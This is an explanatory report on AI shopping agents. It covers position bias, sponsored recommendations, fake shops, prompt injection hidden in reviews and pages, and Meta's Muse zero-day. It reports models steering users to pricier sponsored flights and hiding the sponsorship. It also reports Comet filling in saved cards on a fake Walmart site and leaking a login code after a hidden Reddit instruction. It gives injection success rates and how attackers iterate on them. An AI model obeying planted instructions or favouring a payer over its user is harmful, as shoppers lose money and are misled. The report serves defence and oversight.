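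Later results are mixed. In an updated version of their study, Allouah and colleagues found that newer models had improved at simple tasks with one clearly best product. However, a product's position still strongly influenced their choices, and different models favoured different positions. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) found much smaller effects in hotel recommendations. On average, models recommended a hotel 3.7 percentage points less often when it was fifth on the list than when it was first. Most models were close to neutral, but Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the first hotel an advantage of about 26 points.

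*A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) tested six leading models on web pages designed to influence their choices. Reasoning helped mainly the strongest models resist options the page had preselected. But it also made agents more responsive to influences that work by giving the reader something to think about.

### How sellers try to win over agents

Shops have long tried to rank high in search results, and some, such as John Lewis, now plan content for AI systems too. This can help shoppers when the retailer is honest, since an agent cannot recommend headphones as wireless if the product page omits that detail.

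Allouah and colleagues tested how much more often AI agents would buy a product if its description were reworded. They gave a second AI model the product's description and its competitors' market shares, and asked it to rewrite the description to appeal to the buying agent without inventing any features. The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. In three-quarters of cases, the new wording made no statistically significant difference. Some of the other changes were very large, including a rise of 21.8 points for a mouse pad when GPT-4.1 was the buyer.

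For headphones, *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) measures this kind of influence by how much more a seller could charge for a pair with a certain phrase in its listing before the agent became indifferent between it and an identical pair without the phrase. For GPT-4o, an appeal to authority was worth 19.8% of the price, while a claim of scarcity was worth only 1.6%. A shop with the right endorsement could therefore add about $34 to the price of a $174 pair, though the information in the endorsement, even if true, may not be worth that much to the shopper.

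Sellers may also learn from the agent how much they can charge. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) had an AI agent shop for a person described in words, without a stated budget. From the conversation alone, the seller's side could estimate almost exactly how much that person was willing to pay. Alavi and Nozari argue that better instructions can't fix this, because an agent has to reflect what its user is like to shop well for them.

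Some retailers would rather limit their dealings with shopping agents. Bob Hedges, a former chief data officer at Visa, gives two examples in *Who Does the Agent Work For?* The hotel company Wyndham built an app inside ChatGPT, then found that it couldn't get basic figures on how customers used it. The pizza chain Little Caesars kept purchases off ChatGPT to retain the customer relationship and the data.

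### When someone pays for the recommendation

The company that runs the agent can have a financial interest in what the agent buys. It may sell advertising, take a commission from the shop, or charge merchants for using its checkout. It may also own the shop, as Amazon does with its shopping assistant Rufus. Each of these arrangements gives the company a reason to prefer one purchase over another, though an agent could still buy in the shopper's interest under any of them.

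AI companies also need advertising revenue. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users but only a little over 50 million consumer subscribers, according to *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026). OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in January 2026, and within six weeks it was reportedly earning from them at a rate of about $100 million a year. Google had already put ads into its AI search summaries. Some services deliver ads directly to agents along with the tools they use, a practice that *Ads for Agents* (2026) sets out to measure.

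*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how 23 models handle a conflict between the user's interests and the company's. Each model acted as a booking assistant for a travel company that earned commissions from certain airlines. The company's standing instructions encouraged the model to favour those airlines but did not require it. The model then had to recommend one of two flights, and the sponsored one cost almost twice as much.

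Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials and GPT-5.1 in 50%, compared with 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight 64% of the time to people who seemed well off and 49% of the time to those who seemed poorer.

This was arguably obedience, since the travel company had asked for it, and a human sales assistant might do the same. But most customers know that a sales assistant works for the shop, while people who ask a chatbot for advice may assume that it works for them.

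Most of the models recommended the sponsored flight less often when Wu and colleagues told them to consider only the customer, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more often, in many cases more than 90% of the time. A company that intends its agent to put customers first therefore still has to test whether it does.

Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiment on 12 models, including two that the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2026. The ten models that anyone can download recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average. Their rates ranged from 17% for Microsoft's small Phi-4-mini to 81% for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B.

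When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, that average fell from 47% to 1%, and for the two OpenAI models in the test it fell from 53% to zero. The models could evidently tell which flight was the better deal, and a short request got them to act on it. A shopper whose agent buys without any conversation has no natural chance to make that request, so the agent's operator would have to build the comparison in.

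Small technical choices can distort such tests. In an early run by Maier and colleagues, the sponsored rate was 4.7%, while the original results implied about 65%, because the AI model grading the answers ran out of space before giving its verdicts. A company that tested its own agent carelessly could make the same mistake and report in good faith that the agent buys in the shopper's interest.

Some evidence also comes from two experiments by Salvi and colleagues, described in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), in which 2,012 real people chose eBooks. A chatbot that actively promoted randomly chosen sponsored titles persuaded many more people to pick them than ordinary search placement did. When participants could then keep the book or take $1 instead, the groups' choices did not differ significantly, so the experiment did not show that the chatbot had left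 people with books they valued less.

These studies tested models under instructions that researchers wrote, and none shows that payments change what Muse or ChatGPT chooses. According to the marketing company Goodie, OpenAI places ads below ChatGPT's answers and promises "answer independence". That separation works while a person is looking at the screen, but if an agent buys on its own, nobody sees the ad, and an advertiser benefits only if its payment influences the purchase itself.

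### A $15 loss that breaks no instruction

Suppose a shopper asks an agent to buy wireless, noise-cancelling headphones for no more than $200. Two shops sell the same pair with the same delivery date and returns policy. One charges $174 and the other $189, including postage, and the agent buys the $189 pair.

The agent has followed every instruction, but the shopper has lost $15. A full audit trail would show a valid request, an order within the limit, and a parcel that arrived on time. The shopper has no obvious grounds for a chargeback and will probably never learn about the cheaper pair. If the same thing happened in 100,000 orders, shoppers would lose $1.5 million in total, but no single shopper would have lost enough to bother complaining.

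Several different causes could lead to this purchase:

| Why the agent chose the $189 pair | Who benefits | Would a sponsorship label reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| It stopped at the first acceptable offer | The dearer shop, by luck | No |
| An endorsement in the listing swayed it | The dearer shop | No |
| Its operator earns a higher commission there | The operator and the dearer shop | Yes, if the operator is honest |
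| Its operator owns the dearer shop | The operator | Only if the label covers ownership |
| The shop hid an instruction in its page | The dearer shop | No |

If the cheaper shop pays the agent's operator a 2% commission and the more expensive one pays 6%, the operator earns $3.48 from the first sale and $11.34 from the second. Each time the agent chooses the more expensive shop, the operator earns almost $8 more and the customer pays $15 more.

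An operator has good reason to correct ordinary errors, which annoy customers and earn it nothing. It also has good reason to stop hidden instructions, which are attacks that benefit an outsider. But when the operator earns a commission on a sale, it would have to give up income to help the customer. It could increase that income without telling the agent to overcharge anyone, by testing two versions of its ranking and keeping the one that brings in more money.

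An error can also turn into a conflict of interest. If an agent favours the first product on a list, the shopper may lose money by accident. If the company that controls the list notices and starts selling the first position, it profits from the error and has less reason to fix it.

### What disclosure would and would not reveal

The banks want AI companies to be more open about how agents make decisions. At a minimum, the operator in the example would have to tell the shopper about its 6% commission.

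Wu and colleagues' results suggest that AI models won't reliably do this unprompted. In another test, the user asked for a flight on an airline that was not a sponsor. When the models mentioned a sponsored alternative, they didn't make the sponsorship clear about 65% of the time. For Claude 4.5 Opus, which had been relatively reluctant to recommend sponsored flights, the figure was 98%. The models did not give false facts about either flight, but Wu and colleagues note that hiding a sponsorship could still break American rules on deceptive advertising, which cover rankings that look objective but depend on payment.

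Shoppers may not notice the influence. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) found that instructing chatbots to include ads made them only about 2% worse on certain benchmarks, so their answers could remain fluent and useful while favouring an advertiser.

A sponsorship label would still leave out much of what went wrong in the headphone example, including that a $174 pair existed and that the agent had stopped searching too early. A notice on every purchase that the company "may earn a commission" would be accurate, but most people would soon stop reading it. If the agent buys without asking, the shopper sees the notice only after paying.

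Showing the lowest price the agent found for the same product, and how many shops it checked, would help more. The shopper in the example could then see the $15 difference and ask the reason for it. The number of shops matters because the shopper would not see the difference if the agent had never checked the cheaper shop.

Showing more products can cause its own problems. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) sets out a theoretical model in which an assistant ranks the best option correctly but still leads the shopper to a worse one by displaying an alternative beside it. Even if everything on the screen is true, someone who would be happiest with a $120 pair might see a $195 pair next to it, start comparing features they had not cared about, and buy the expensive one.

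Outside tests could find biases that an operator doesn't disclose or doesn't know about. An auditor could send an agent the same shopping request many times, changing only which shop pays a commission, and see whether its choices change. Allouah and colleagues propose public dashboards that would show how strongly each agent responds to price, ratings, position and labels. The results would need regular updates because a new version of a model can behave quite differently.

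Some campaigners want a legal duty as well. *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, a report by Sally Hubbard for the Open Markets Institute, argues that policymakers must make agents work for their users or ensure that users know when they don't. The Capitol Forum's *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* goes further and calls for a fiduciary standard, the duty of loyalty that the law places on people such as trustees. It predicts that AI companies will reply that their systems are too complex to guarantee loyalty, and argues that this would be a reason not to release the agents.

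Such a duty would be fairly easy to apply to identical headphones at two prices. It would be much harder to apply if one pair had better sound and another had longer battery life, because a court would need to know what the shopper cared about, and the shopper may not have told the agent. A court would not need to know that to enforce a ban on choosing the more expensive of two identical offers because the operator earns more from it.

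Banks that build their own agents would face the same conflict. Hedges warns that a bank's agent designed to sell more of the bank's products would attract the same suspicion as AI companies do.

### Why agents may still serve shoppers better

The fairest way to judge a shopping agent is to compare it with how people shop now. Search engines and online shops already sell prominent places in their results, and many buyers look at only a few results. An agent with some bias could still get its user a better deal than the user would find in an hour of tired browsing.

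Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, compared 7,000 shopping sessions by five AI models with data on real consumers. The agents searched more widely than people did, and a low position in the results had less effect on whether they looked at a product. They were instead least likely to inspect products in the middle of the list. Position affected which product they chose mainly when the models used little reasoning. A cheap, fast agent may therefore serve its user worse than a slower one built on the same model.

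*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) also found that position influenced most AI models less than it influenced people. Agents can also do well on price. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, GPT-4o was given two identical products, one of them 10% more expensive, and chose the expensive one only 1% of the time. The $174 and $189 headphones differ in price by a little under 9%, so an agent that saw both offers side by side, with no endorsement or commission involved, would probably save the shopper the $15.

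Economists see larger possible gains. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, examine how markets could change when software searches, negotiates and communicates for people. Few shoppers would write to 20 shops to ask for a discount on headphones, but an agent could do it in minutes. *The User Asks, Platforms Compete* (2026) describes another possible change. Today a shopper usually picks a platform and then sees the products it selects. With an agent, the shopper can state a need first and let platforms compete for the sale.

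Shoppers who let the agent choose for them could avoid one source of bad choices. In the model in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, they never see the tempting $195 pair beside the $120 one. Whether shoppers end up better off overall depends on how the market adjusts.

These benefits depend on the agent being able to search across shops and on its operator not taking payment to influence what it picks. Agents also increase the risk that many shoppers make the same mistake. People shopping for themselves make different mistakes, which partly cancel out across a market. Allouah and colleagues found that agents often concentrated their purchases on a few products and ignored others entirely. If millions of people use the same agent, one bias can affect all of their purchases, and a model update can suddenly change which sellers benefit.

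## Fake shops, impostor agents and hidden instructions

Criminals can exploit the same agents that shops win over with well-worded listings. They can take payment and send nothing, or collect a card number to use elsewhere. The banks named scams, impostor shops and compromised agents among the risks, and since 2025 researchers have tested how easily some of these attacks work.

### Shops that exist only to take the money

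A fake shop copies a retailer's name, photographs and layout, then keeps the customer's money or card details. Such sites are cheap to make. The security company Netcraft found 100,000 AI-generated sites impersonating almost 200 brands, according to an article from the University of Virginia.

In 2025 the security company Guardio tested an AI browser on a fake shop. Guardio's *Scamlexity* describes how one request to Lovable, a website-building tool, produced a convincing "Walmart" site. The testers opened it in Perplexity's AI browser, Comet, whose assistant can click and fill in forms, and told the assistant to buy an Apple Watch. In some runs, Comet filled in the address and card details saved in the browser and completed the order without asking. In others it refused or handed the checkout back to the person. Guardio writes only that it ran the test "multiple times", so the result shows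 that an agent could fail this way but not how often.

Guardio, which sells protection against scams, sent Comet directly to the fake shop. An agent that has to find a shop itself can also pick a fake one. The Green Sheet, a payments trade magazine, reports that the British scam-detection service Ask Silver found sites impersonating established British retailers among ChatGPT's shopping recommendations.

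A person at the checkout might notice an odd web address or wonder why Walmart's site looks unfinished. According to Guardio, Comet had plenty of such clues but carried on with its task of buying a watch. When an agent only recommends a shop, the person still sees the page, though the recommendation may make them less careful.

Several companies could still stop the payment. The agent's operator could refuse to buy from a site that appeared last week. If the shop takes cards, its acquirer can close its account, and the card's issuer can decline a charge from a merchant with no history. Comet checked Google's list of dangerous sites, but that didn't stop Guardio's brand-new shop.

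The Green Sheet argues that the payments industry has put far more effort into verifying agents than into verifying sellers. PayPal, for example, automatically enrolled millions of merchants for AI shopping and treated their existing membership as a sign that they were legitimate.

### Instructions hidden in a page

In prompt injection, an attacker places text where an AI agent will read it, intending the agent to treat it as an instruction. This works because a language model receives the shopper's request and the shop's page together as text and has no reliable way to tell them apart. The attacker's text can be in a product review, a seller's description or an email, and is sometimes invisible to people.

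Suppose an instruction hidden in a review redirects the headphone order to another seller's $195 pair. A person would ignore a review telling them to buy something else, but when an agent reads the reviews, no person sees the instruction. The issuer sees an ordinary charge from a real shop and has little reason to decline it. The marketplace could remove the text, and the agent's operator could screen the page or ask the shopper before paying.

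The best-known early demonstration targeted an account rather than a purchase. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Kaul Sahib, describes a flaw that researchers at Brave, which makes a competing browser, found in Perplexity's Comet browser in July 2025. The researchers hid instructions in a Reddit comment. When a user asked Comet to summarise the page, the assistant collected the user's email address and a login code from their open mailbox, then posted both where an attacker could read them. The attacker could then take over the user's Perplexity account.

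Perplexity's first fix came two days after Brave's report but was incomplete. A later fix seemed to work, and Brave published its findings on 20 August, but further tests showed that the problem remained. Kaul Sahib writes in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that Brave's later disclosures showed a weakness across the industry and that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations in its ChatGPT Atlas browser. Both demonstrations are more than a year old, and reports of a flaw in Meta's Muse followed in 2026.

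### Bots that pose as a customer's agent

A criminal with a stolen card can also deceive the shop with a program that poses as an ordinary customer's agent. Shops that let agents in to avoid losing sales may let this one in too. *Banks, bots and buying* (Leonards, 2025) quotes warnings from several payment and fraud specialists, including Xavier Sheikrojan of the fraud-prevention company Signifyd, who says fraudsters are already experimenting with bots that imitate legitimate agents. The article gives no cases or amounts, and Signifyd sells protection against this kind of fraud.

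The shop can't rely on its usual checks of how a buyer behaves, but it can still compare the delivery address with those on earlier orders. Cryptographic proof of an agent's identity could also expose a bot posing as ChatGPT. The issuer can ask the real cardholder to confirm the purchase in the bank's app, which the criminal may not be able to open.

### Agent accounts in a criminal's hands

A criminal who gets into a shopper's real agent account doesn't need to imitate anything, because the agent and the payment token are both genuine. James Fry of the payment processor Worldpay told Leonards that an agent with valid credentials and permissions can look legitimate to systems that check nothing else. A compromised agent can submit large numbers of orders that all appear authorised. Panellists in American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* made much the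 same point about banks, which built their defences for people and now face software that uses a customer's credentials.

Thieves take over ordinary shopping accounts too, but an agent account may give them access to many shops at once. Its owner also has less reason to be alarmed by an unfamiliar order. Someone who sees a charge for headphones they didn't order may assume that their agent found a good price.

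The agent's operator has the best chance of stopping the theft. It can ask for a fingerprint or face scan when somebody logs in from a new device or changes the delivery address. The merchant may also notice the new address, and the issuer may become suspicious of repeated purchases, such as five pairs of headphones in an hour.

### Customers who falsely blame the agent

A customer may order headphones through an agent, receive them, and then tell the bank that the agent acted alone. Customers filed false disputes before AI agents existed, but the merchant could show that the customer had clicked the order button. Sheikrojan says that when the purchase takes place inside an AI service, the merchant gets no browsing data or device signals, and sometimes no clear record of consent.

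No fraud check can stop this payment in advance, because the customer did want the headphones. The issuer has to decide the dispute afterwards, and the agent's operator may have the only record of the conversation. An honest customer can make the same claim, either because the agent misunderstood them or because they forgot a permission they gave in March. The missing record hurts that customer as much as it hurts an honest merchant.

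### When an agent types the card number

If an agent types a full card number into a fake shop's page, its user can lose far more than the price of the order. A $200 limit on the agent doesn't apply to a thief, who can try the card at other shops until the issuer blocks it or the credit runs out.

A web page can record what is entered in a form before anyone presses the button to pay, so a confirmation at the last step may come too late to protect the card details. To prevent this, the shopper would have to approve the shop before the agent fills in the form.

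In Guardio's test, Comet took the card from the browser's saved details. A shopper who saved a card years earlier can therefore expose it without giving the agent its number. Removing saved cards from any browser that an agent controls prevents this, but the shopper then has to enter the card for each purchase.

Which?'s *Essential tips to stay safe when shopping online* warns that chatbots may suggest scam shops, and advises people who are unsure about a site to pay with a digital wallet or a virtual card. Both hide the main card's number from the shop, as a payment token does when an agent pays. None of these methods recovers $189 that the shopper has already paid to a fake shop, but they make it much harder for the thief to take more.

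### Attack rates measured in 2026

In *Who Pays the Price?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested prompt injection in a mock online shop with a working checkout. They planted instructions only where ordinary sellers and reviewers can write, such as in reviews and product details. Two browser agents, each running on either GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash, then shopped there. The attacks succeeded in 42% to 69% of runs, depending on the combination of agent and model. Both models are now old, and the researchers added no defences.

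Attacks that tried to make the agent buy a particular product worked best when that product resembled what the shopper wanted. They succeeded in 71% of runs with one agent and 79% with the other when the two products were in the same category, but in only 31% and 28% when they were not. A shopper who asked for headphones is therefore more likely to get the wrong headphones than a blender, and is less likely to notice the mistake than if a blender arrived.

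In a small experiment, Wang and colleagues also added false promotional claims to the image of a 15-pack of Diet Pepsi, which raised its share of the agent's choices from 10% to 77%. Giving the product a low rating brought its share back down to 23%.

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used attacks from real websites. The team, which included Perplexity researchers, began with about 1.1 million suspicious pages that a publicly available browser agent had read over the previous year. AI models judged that 58,036 of them contained an instruction meant to redirect an agent. This shows that people plant such instructions outside laboratories, but not how common they are on the web, because the researchers selected pages that looked suspicious.

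Chen and colleagues then ran the attacks against seven agents in a closed test environment. If an attack failed, other AI models studied the agent's response and rewrote the attack, for up to 64 attempts. With the original wording, success rates were between 0.5% and 4.0%. With rewriting, they rose to 31% for Claude Sonnet 5, 65% for GPT-5.5 and between 79% and 95% for the other five. The strongest models of autumn 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra, were not among the seven.

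AI companies' own results show that an attack's success depends heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reports that one attack on Claude Opus 4.6, a model released in February 2026, failed all 200 times in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, which is closer to what a shopping agent does, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) similarly reports that attacks typed directly into a chat with GPT-5.6 rarely worked, while those that arrived through tools and outside content worked more often.

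Newer models resist attacks better, though OpenAI said in December 2025 that some attacks on AI browsers would probably persist, according to Fortune (2025). By July 2026, Anthropic reported no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

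| Test | Attempts | Safeguards | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents in a mock shop (Wang and colleagues) | One attack per run, 468 runs for each agent and model | None added | 42–69% |
| Seven browser agents, original attacks (Chen and colleagues) | One for each of 1,024 tasks | No added detector | 0.5–4.0% |
| The same agents, rewritten attacks (Chen and colleagues) | Up to 64 for each task | No added detector | 31–95% |
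| Claude Opus 4.6 operating a screen (VentureBeat) | 200 | None | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 operating a screen (VentureBeat) | 200 | Anthropic's | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 in a browser (The Decoder) | 129 scenarios | Anthropic's own software | 0% |

These rates can't be compared directly, because each test had its own attackers and its own definition of success. Opus 5's zero failures in 129 scenarios is an impressive result, but it does not prove that the true failure rate is zero. If each scenario were one independent attempt, an agent that failed 2.3% of the time would still pass all 129 in about one of every 20 such tests.

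### Why a 1% success rate can still matter

Anthropic has called a 1% success rate for attacks a meaningful risk. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100).

If a model ignores a hidden instruction once, it will probably ignore the same text again, so repeating an attack helps less than it would if the attempts were independent. In Gray Swan's 2025 test of Claude Opus 4.5, reported by The Decoder, a single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time, and at least one of 100 attempts succeeded 63% of the time. With independent attempts, the second figure would have been about 99%.

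Attackers also learn from failure, which can raise their success rate. In Chen and colleagues' test, the original attacks worked against GPT-5.5 0.49% of the time. Sixty-four independent attempts at that rate would give a 27% chance of success, but rewriting the attacks raised it to 65%. The original attacks worked more often against Claude Sonnet 5, at 2.05%, which would imply a 73% chance after 64 attempts, but the actual figure was 31%. Comparing the two models only on the original attacks would therefore have wrongly suggested that GPT-5.5 was safer.

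A criminal may not care which shoppers are affected. If 10,000 agents read a review containing hidden instructions and each has a 0.5% chance of following them, 50 shoppers are affected on average, whether or not the attempts are independent. But if all the agents run on the same model, the number could be close to zero one week and in the thousands the next, after the attacker finds wording that works.

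An injection can succeed without stealing any money. Chen and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it made the agent give the answer the attacker wanted. Attacks that required the agent to change something, such as a file or a message, succeeded less often. Their success rate was 8% against Claude Sonnet 5 and 29% against GPT-5.5, compared with 41% and 81% for attacks that only sought an answer.

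To steal money through a payment, the criminal also needs an agent that can pay, a shopper or spending limit that lets the payment through, and an issuer that approves it. Suppose 2% of agents follow the instruction, half of those can pay, one shopper in ten approves the strange order, and the issuer approves 80% of the remaining payments. Then one attempt in 1,250 ends in a payment, or one in 125 if the agent pays without asking the shopper. These numbers are invented, but they show how much can depend on the shopper's approval.

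A dishonest seller who only wants the agent to pick the seller's headphones can succeed more easily, because the order looks normal to everyone involved. In Wang and colleagues' tests, attacks aimed at the shopper succeeded in about half of runs but disrupted the shopper's own task in fewer than one in five.

### Evidence of actual losses

Real losses are much harder to find than successful tests. A writer for Tom's Guide describes ordering from a shop that ChatGPT had recommended. The goods never came, and the real company had no record of the order. The writer calls this "largely a web problem rather than an AI problem" and appears to have ordered and paid personally, not through an AI agent.

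Visa reports that posts mentioning "AI Agent" on underground forums rose by more than 450% over six months. The rise suggests that criminals are interested in agents, but some of the posts may be about using agents for their own work, such as building scam sites. The number of posts also does not measure losses.

General fraud figures don't help much either. The research firm Javelin put the combined cost of identity fraud and scams in 2025 at $38 billion, $9 billion less than the year before, according to American Banker's *Payment fraud continues to vex consumers and banks*. AI shopping agents made far too few purchases to noticeably change a total that large.

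The weaknesses behind the banks' warning are real, but none of these sources documents a case in which a criminal tricked a customer's shopping agent into paying. The sources also do not give a fraud rate for agent purchases or show how much money customers have lost through these weaknesses.

### Defences and what they cost

The simplest defence is for the agent to ask the shopper before paying. In 2025, Chaikin and Kaul Sahib recommended doing this for all sensitive actions, and ChatGPT Wallet does it for every purchase. A person can spot mistakes that break no rules. In PaymentsJournal's *The Fate of Agentic Commerce Hinges on an Elusive Resource* (2026), a software executive gives the hypothetical example of an order for 10,000 rolls of toilet paper.

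Approval takes time, and people who see the same screen every day may stop reading it. The screen also needs to show the shop's web address and whether the shopper has bought there before, because "Walmart, $189" looks just as reassuring when the shop is fake. Customers may tolerate more of this than banks expect. Suzanne Sando, an analyst at Javelin, told American Banker that people increasingly accept such delays because they understand that the delays are meant to protect their payments.

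Spending limits work automatically, but they can also block legitimate purchases. A $200 limit blocks a $189 pair of headphones if the shop adds $15 postage. A limit on each purchase also does little against a thief who makes ten small purchases, so the shopper needs a weekly or monthly limit too.

If the limit exists only in the agent's instructions, a hidden instruction might override it. A limit that the issuer or card network applies to a payment token still holds after somebody has taken control of the agent.

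Operators can also scan pages for hidden instructions before the agent acts on them. These scans can raise false alarms because legitimate pages also contain many instructions, such as "add to basket". In Chen and colleagues' tests, GPT-6 Astra was the best general-purpose model at detecting attacks, but it wrongly flagged 14% to 15% of clean pages. At that rate, an agent that reads 20 clean pages to find headphones would trigger about three false alarms.

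The same team trained a small detector for the job. It wrongly flagged between 1.4% and 7.4% of clean pages, depending on the format it read them in. It cost about 18 cents per 1,000 pages, compared with $19 to $181 for the leading general models. But the team trained and tested it on pages from the same collection, so it may do worse against new kinds of attack.

A separate detector may be worth having even when the agent's own model is good at recognising attacks. In 74% of the cases where a model followed a hidden instruction, the same model had flagged the page as an attack when the researchers asked it to check. The operator therefore can't assume that a model that can recognise an attack will resist it, and has to block the page before the agent starts work on it.

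Safeguards built around a model vary widely in how much they reduce the risk. Anthropic reported that improved safeguards cut the share of browser attacks that succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%, when the attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment. When Opus 4.6 operated a screen with safeguards in place, the attacker still had a better than even chance of success after 200 attempts.

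Brave's researchers also wanted browsers to keep agents out of the user's normal logged-in sessions. An agent shopping for headphones does not need to read email, and without access to the mailbox it cannot pass on a login code sent there. The shopper loses some convenience, because the agent then needs permission to use a saved address or a loyalty account.

Merchants and issuers can also add checks. Fry recommends that merchants look at where an agent comes from, how fast it places orders and whether the address matches, and ask for further proof of identity when an order looks risky. Sheikrojan advises them to label agent orders separately so that they can spot new kinds of fraud early. Every extra check will also turn away some honest customers, and an agent asked for a code at one shop may buy from another.

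Operators could go further and let agents buy only from a list of verified shops. This would have stopped Comet from buying from Guardio's fake Walmart, if the operator had checked the shop's web address as well as its name. It would also shut out honest new shops until they were added to the list, and give whoever keeps the list a lot of power over where agents can shop.

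## Meta's Muse agent: the reported flaw and Amazon's block

Both an agent's operator and a shop can restrict where the agent buys. On 20 September 2026, two days before the banks published their paper, Amazon blocked Muse, the personal agent that Meta had launched on 8 September. On 21 September, a security researcher disclosed a serious flaw in Muse's Mac app.

### What Muse does and what it can reach

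Muse is a general assistant whose tasks include shopping. People message it in its own app or in WhatsApp, and it can send emails, book travel, fill in forms and try to get a bill lowered. According to Meta (2026), it keeps working after the user closes the app and asks for approval when it needs it, for example before a purchase.

To buy the $189 headphones, Muse would open a browser, look through shops' websites and fill in the order form. It can pay with Link, Stripe's digital wallet, which hides the shopper's real card details by issuing a new card number for each purchase, according to SiliconANGLE. When it pays this way, Muse still enters card details into websites, which the banks warned about, but it does so more safely.

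Link's protections also cover lost or damaged goods, price drops and free returns on eligible purchases. If Muse ordered a wired pair by mistake, the shopper might be able to send it back at no cost.

The user chooses which services Muse can connect to, such as email or a calendar, and how much it can do in each. Each user's agent runs on its own virtual machine, a computer simulated in software on Meta's servers. The virtual machine also stores the user's data and logins. A second agent called Sentinel runs on the same machine and checks whatever Muse tries to send to the internet.

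Columbus (2026) reports in *Meta patched Muse's zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* that Sentinel adds the real login credential only as a request leaves the machine. Muse can therefore use a shop account without holding the password, so an instruction hidden in a web page can't make it reveal the password. The instruction might still get Muse to misuse an account it is logged in to.

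Meta also gives each user a complete record of what Muse has done and plans to do. This resembles the audit trail the banks want, but it is for the user. A shop or issuer handling a dispute would have to ask for it.

Users can give an agent more permission than they realize. EconoTimes' *Meta’s Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026) describes a Toronto man, Matt Robb, who let Muse answer messages on Facebook Marketplace without asking him each time. Muse arranged for a buyer to collect a keyboard from his building, and Robb said he had expected another confirmation before anyone came. Meta reviewed the case and found no breach of its privacy controls, which may be correct even though Robb misunderstood what he had allowed.

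### How many people use it

EconoTimes traces the figure of 10 million US downloads in 40 days to the app research firm Sensor Tower, though it is often credited to Meta, including by Birch. In Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) on 21 October, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse in a month and a half, and that about a quarter of them used it on any given day. That would be about 2.5 million people, the same as Sensor Tower's estimate for 16 October.

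Zuckerberg said shopping was the most common use of Muse. More than a quarter of its users shopped with it, and their average purchase was over $200. That figure is believable, since Forter's average for agent orders in the holiday season was $218.

He did not give the number of purchases. If 2.5 million people had each bought one thing for $200, they would have spent $500 million, about 3% of what Americans spent online on Cyber Monday alone. Muse could therefore be a great success for Meta while agents still placed well under 1% of orders. A few expensive purchases among many small ones may also have raised the average.

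Some of the growth came from promotion. Sensor Tower estimated that 39% of Meta's advertising spending in the first weeks of October went to promoting Muse. But many people evidently found the app useful, because 30% of US users came back a week after installing it, compared with an average of 19% for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok.

Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Zuckerberg gave no rate. The fee could give Meta the same conflict of interest as any operator that earns a commission.

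At launch, Meta promised that Muse would not share conversations with its advertising systems. On the October call, Zuckerberg described an option for users who want Muse to improve the ads and other content they see across Meta's apps. This is compatible with the promise if users really choose it, but Meta will have good reason to make the option easy to choose.

### The flaw in the Mac app

Patrick Wardle, who founded the Objective-See Foundation and once worked for NASA and the US National Security Agency, disclosed the flaw in the Mac version of Muse on 21 September, four days after Meta released it. The flaw let malicious software already running on a Mac take over the credential that controls the user's agent, without special permission from the operating system. Reporters called it a zero-day, meaning a weakness that becomes known before the maker has a fix.

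Anyone with that credential could direct Muse in the user's place. In his demonstration, Wardle used a compromised session to get the location of a linked iPhone in Barcelona and start a Bluetooth scan on it. The Mac app could also read files, messages, notes and calendars if the user had allowed it, so an attacker might have gained much more from users who had granted those permissions.

Wardle's demonstration, as Columbus describes it, did not include a purchase. Muse is supposed to check with the user before buying anything, so the risk to shoppers depends heavily on whether a hijacked session could have passed that check. The one-time card numbers would have been little help, because they protect the card from a dishonest shop, not from someone who controls the agent.

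David Singleton, an executive at Meta Superintelligence Labs, replied that an attacker could not use the flaw remotely and already had to be running software on the Mac. Wardle pointed out that criminals can get such software onto a Mac by tricking people into pasting a command into it. The two claims are compatible, since the flaw made an infected Mac more dangerous but did not give attackers a way into a clean one. An infection could spread to the agent and the services connected to it.

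Meta fixed the app within a day. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Meta Muse already has a majorly worrying zero-day security issue*, still reported on 22 September that there was no patch, but Wardle confirmed the fix the same day. Columbus reports no attack on a real user and notes that Wardle had not broken the protections around Muse's virtual machines.

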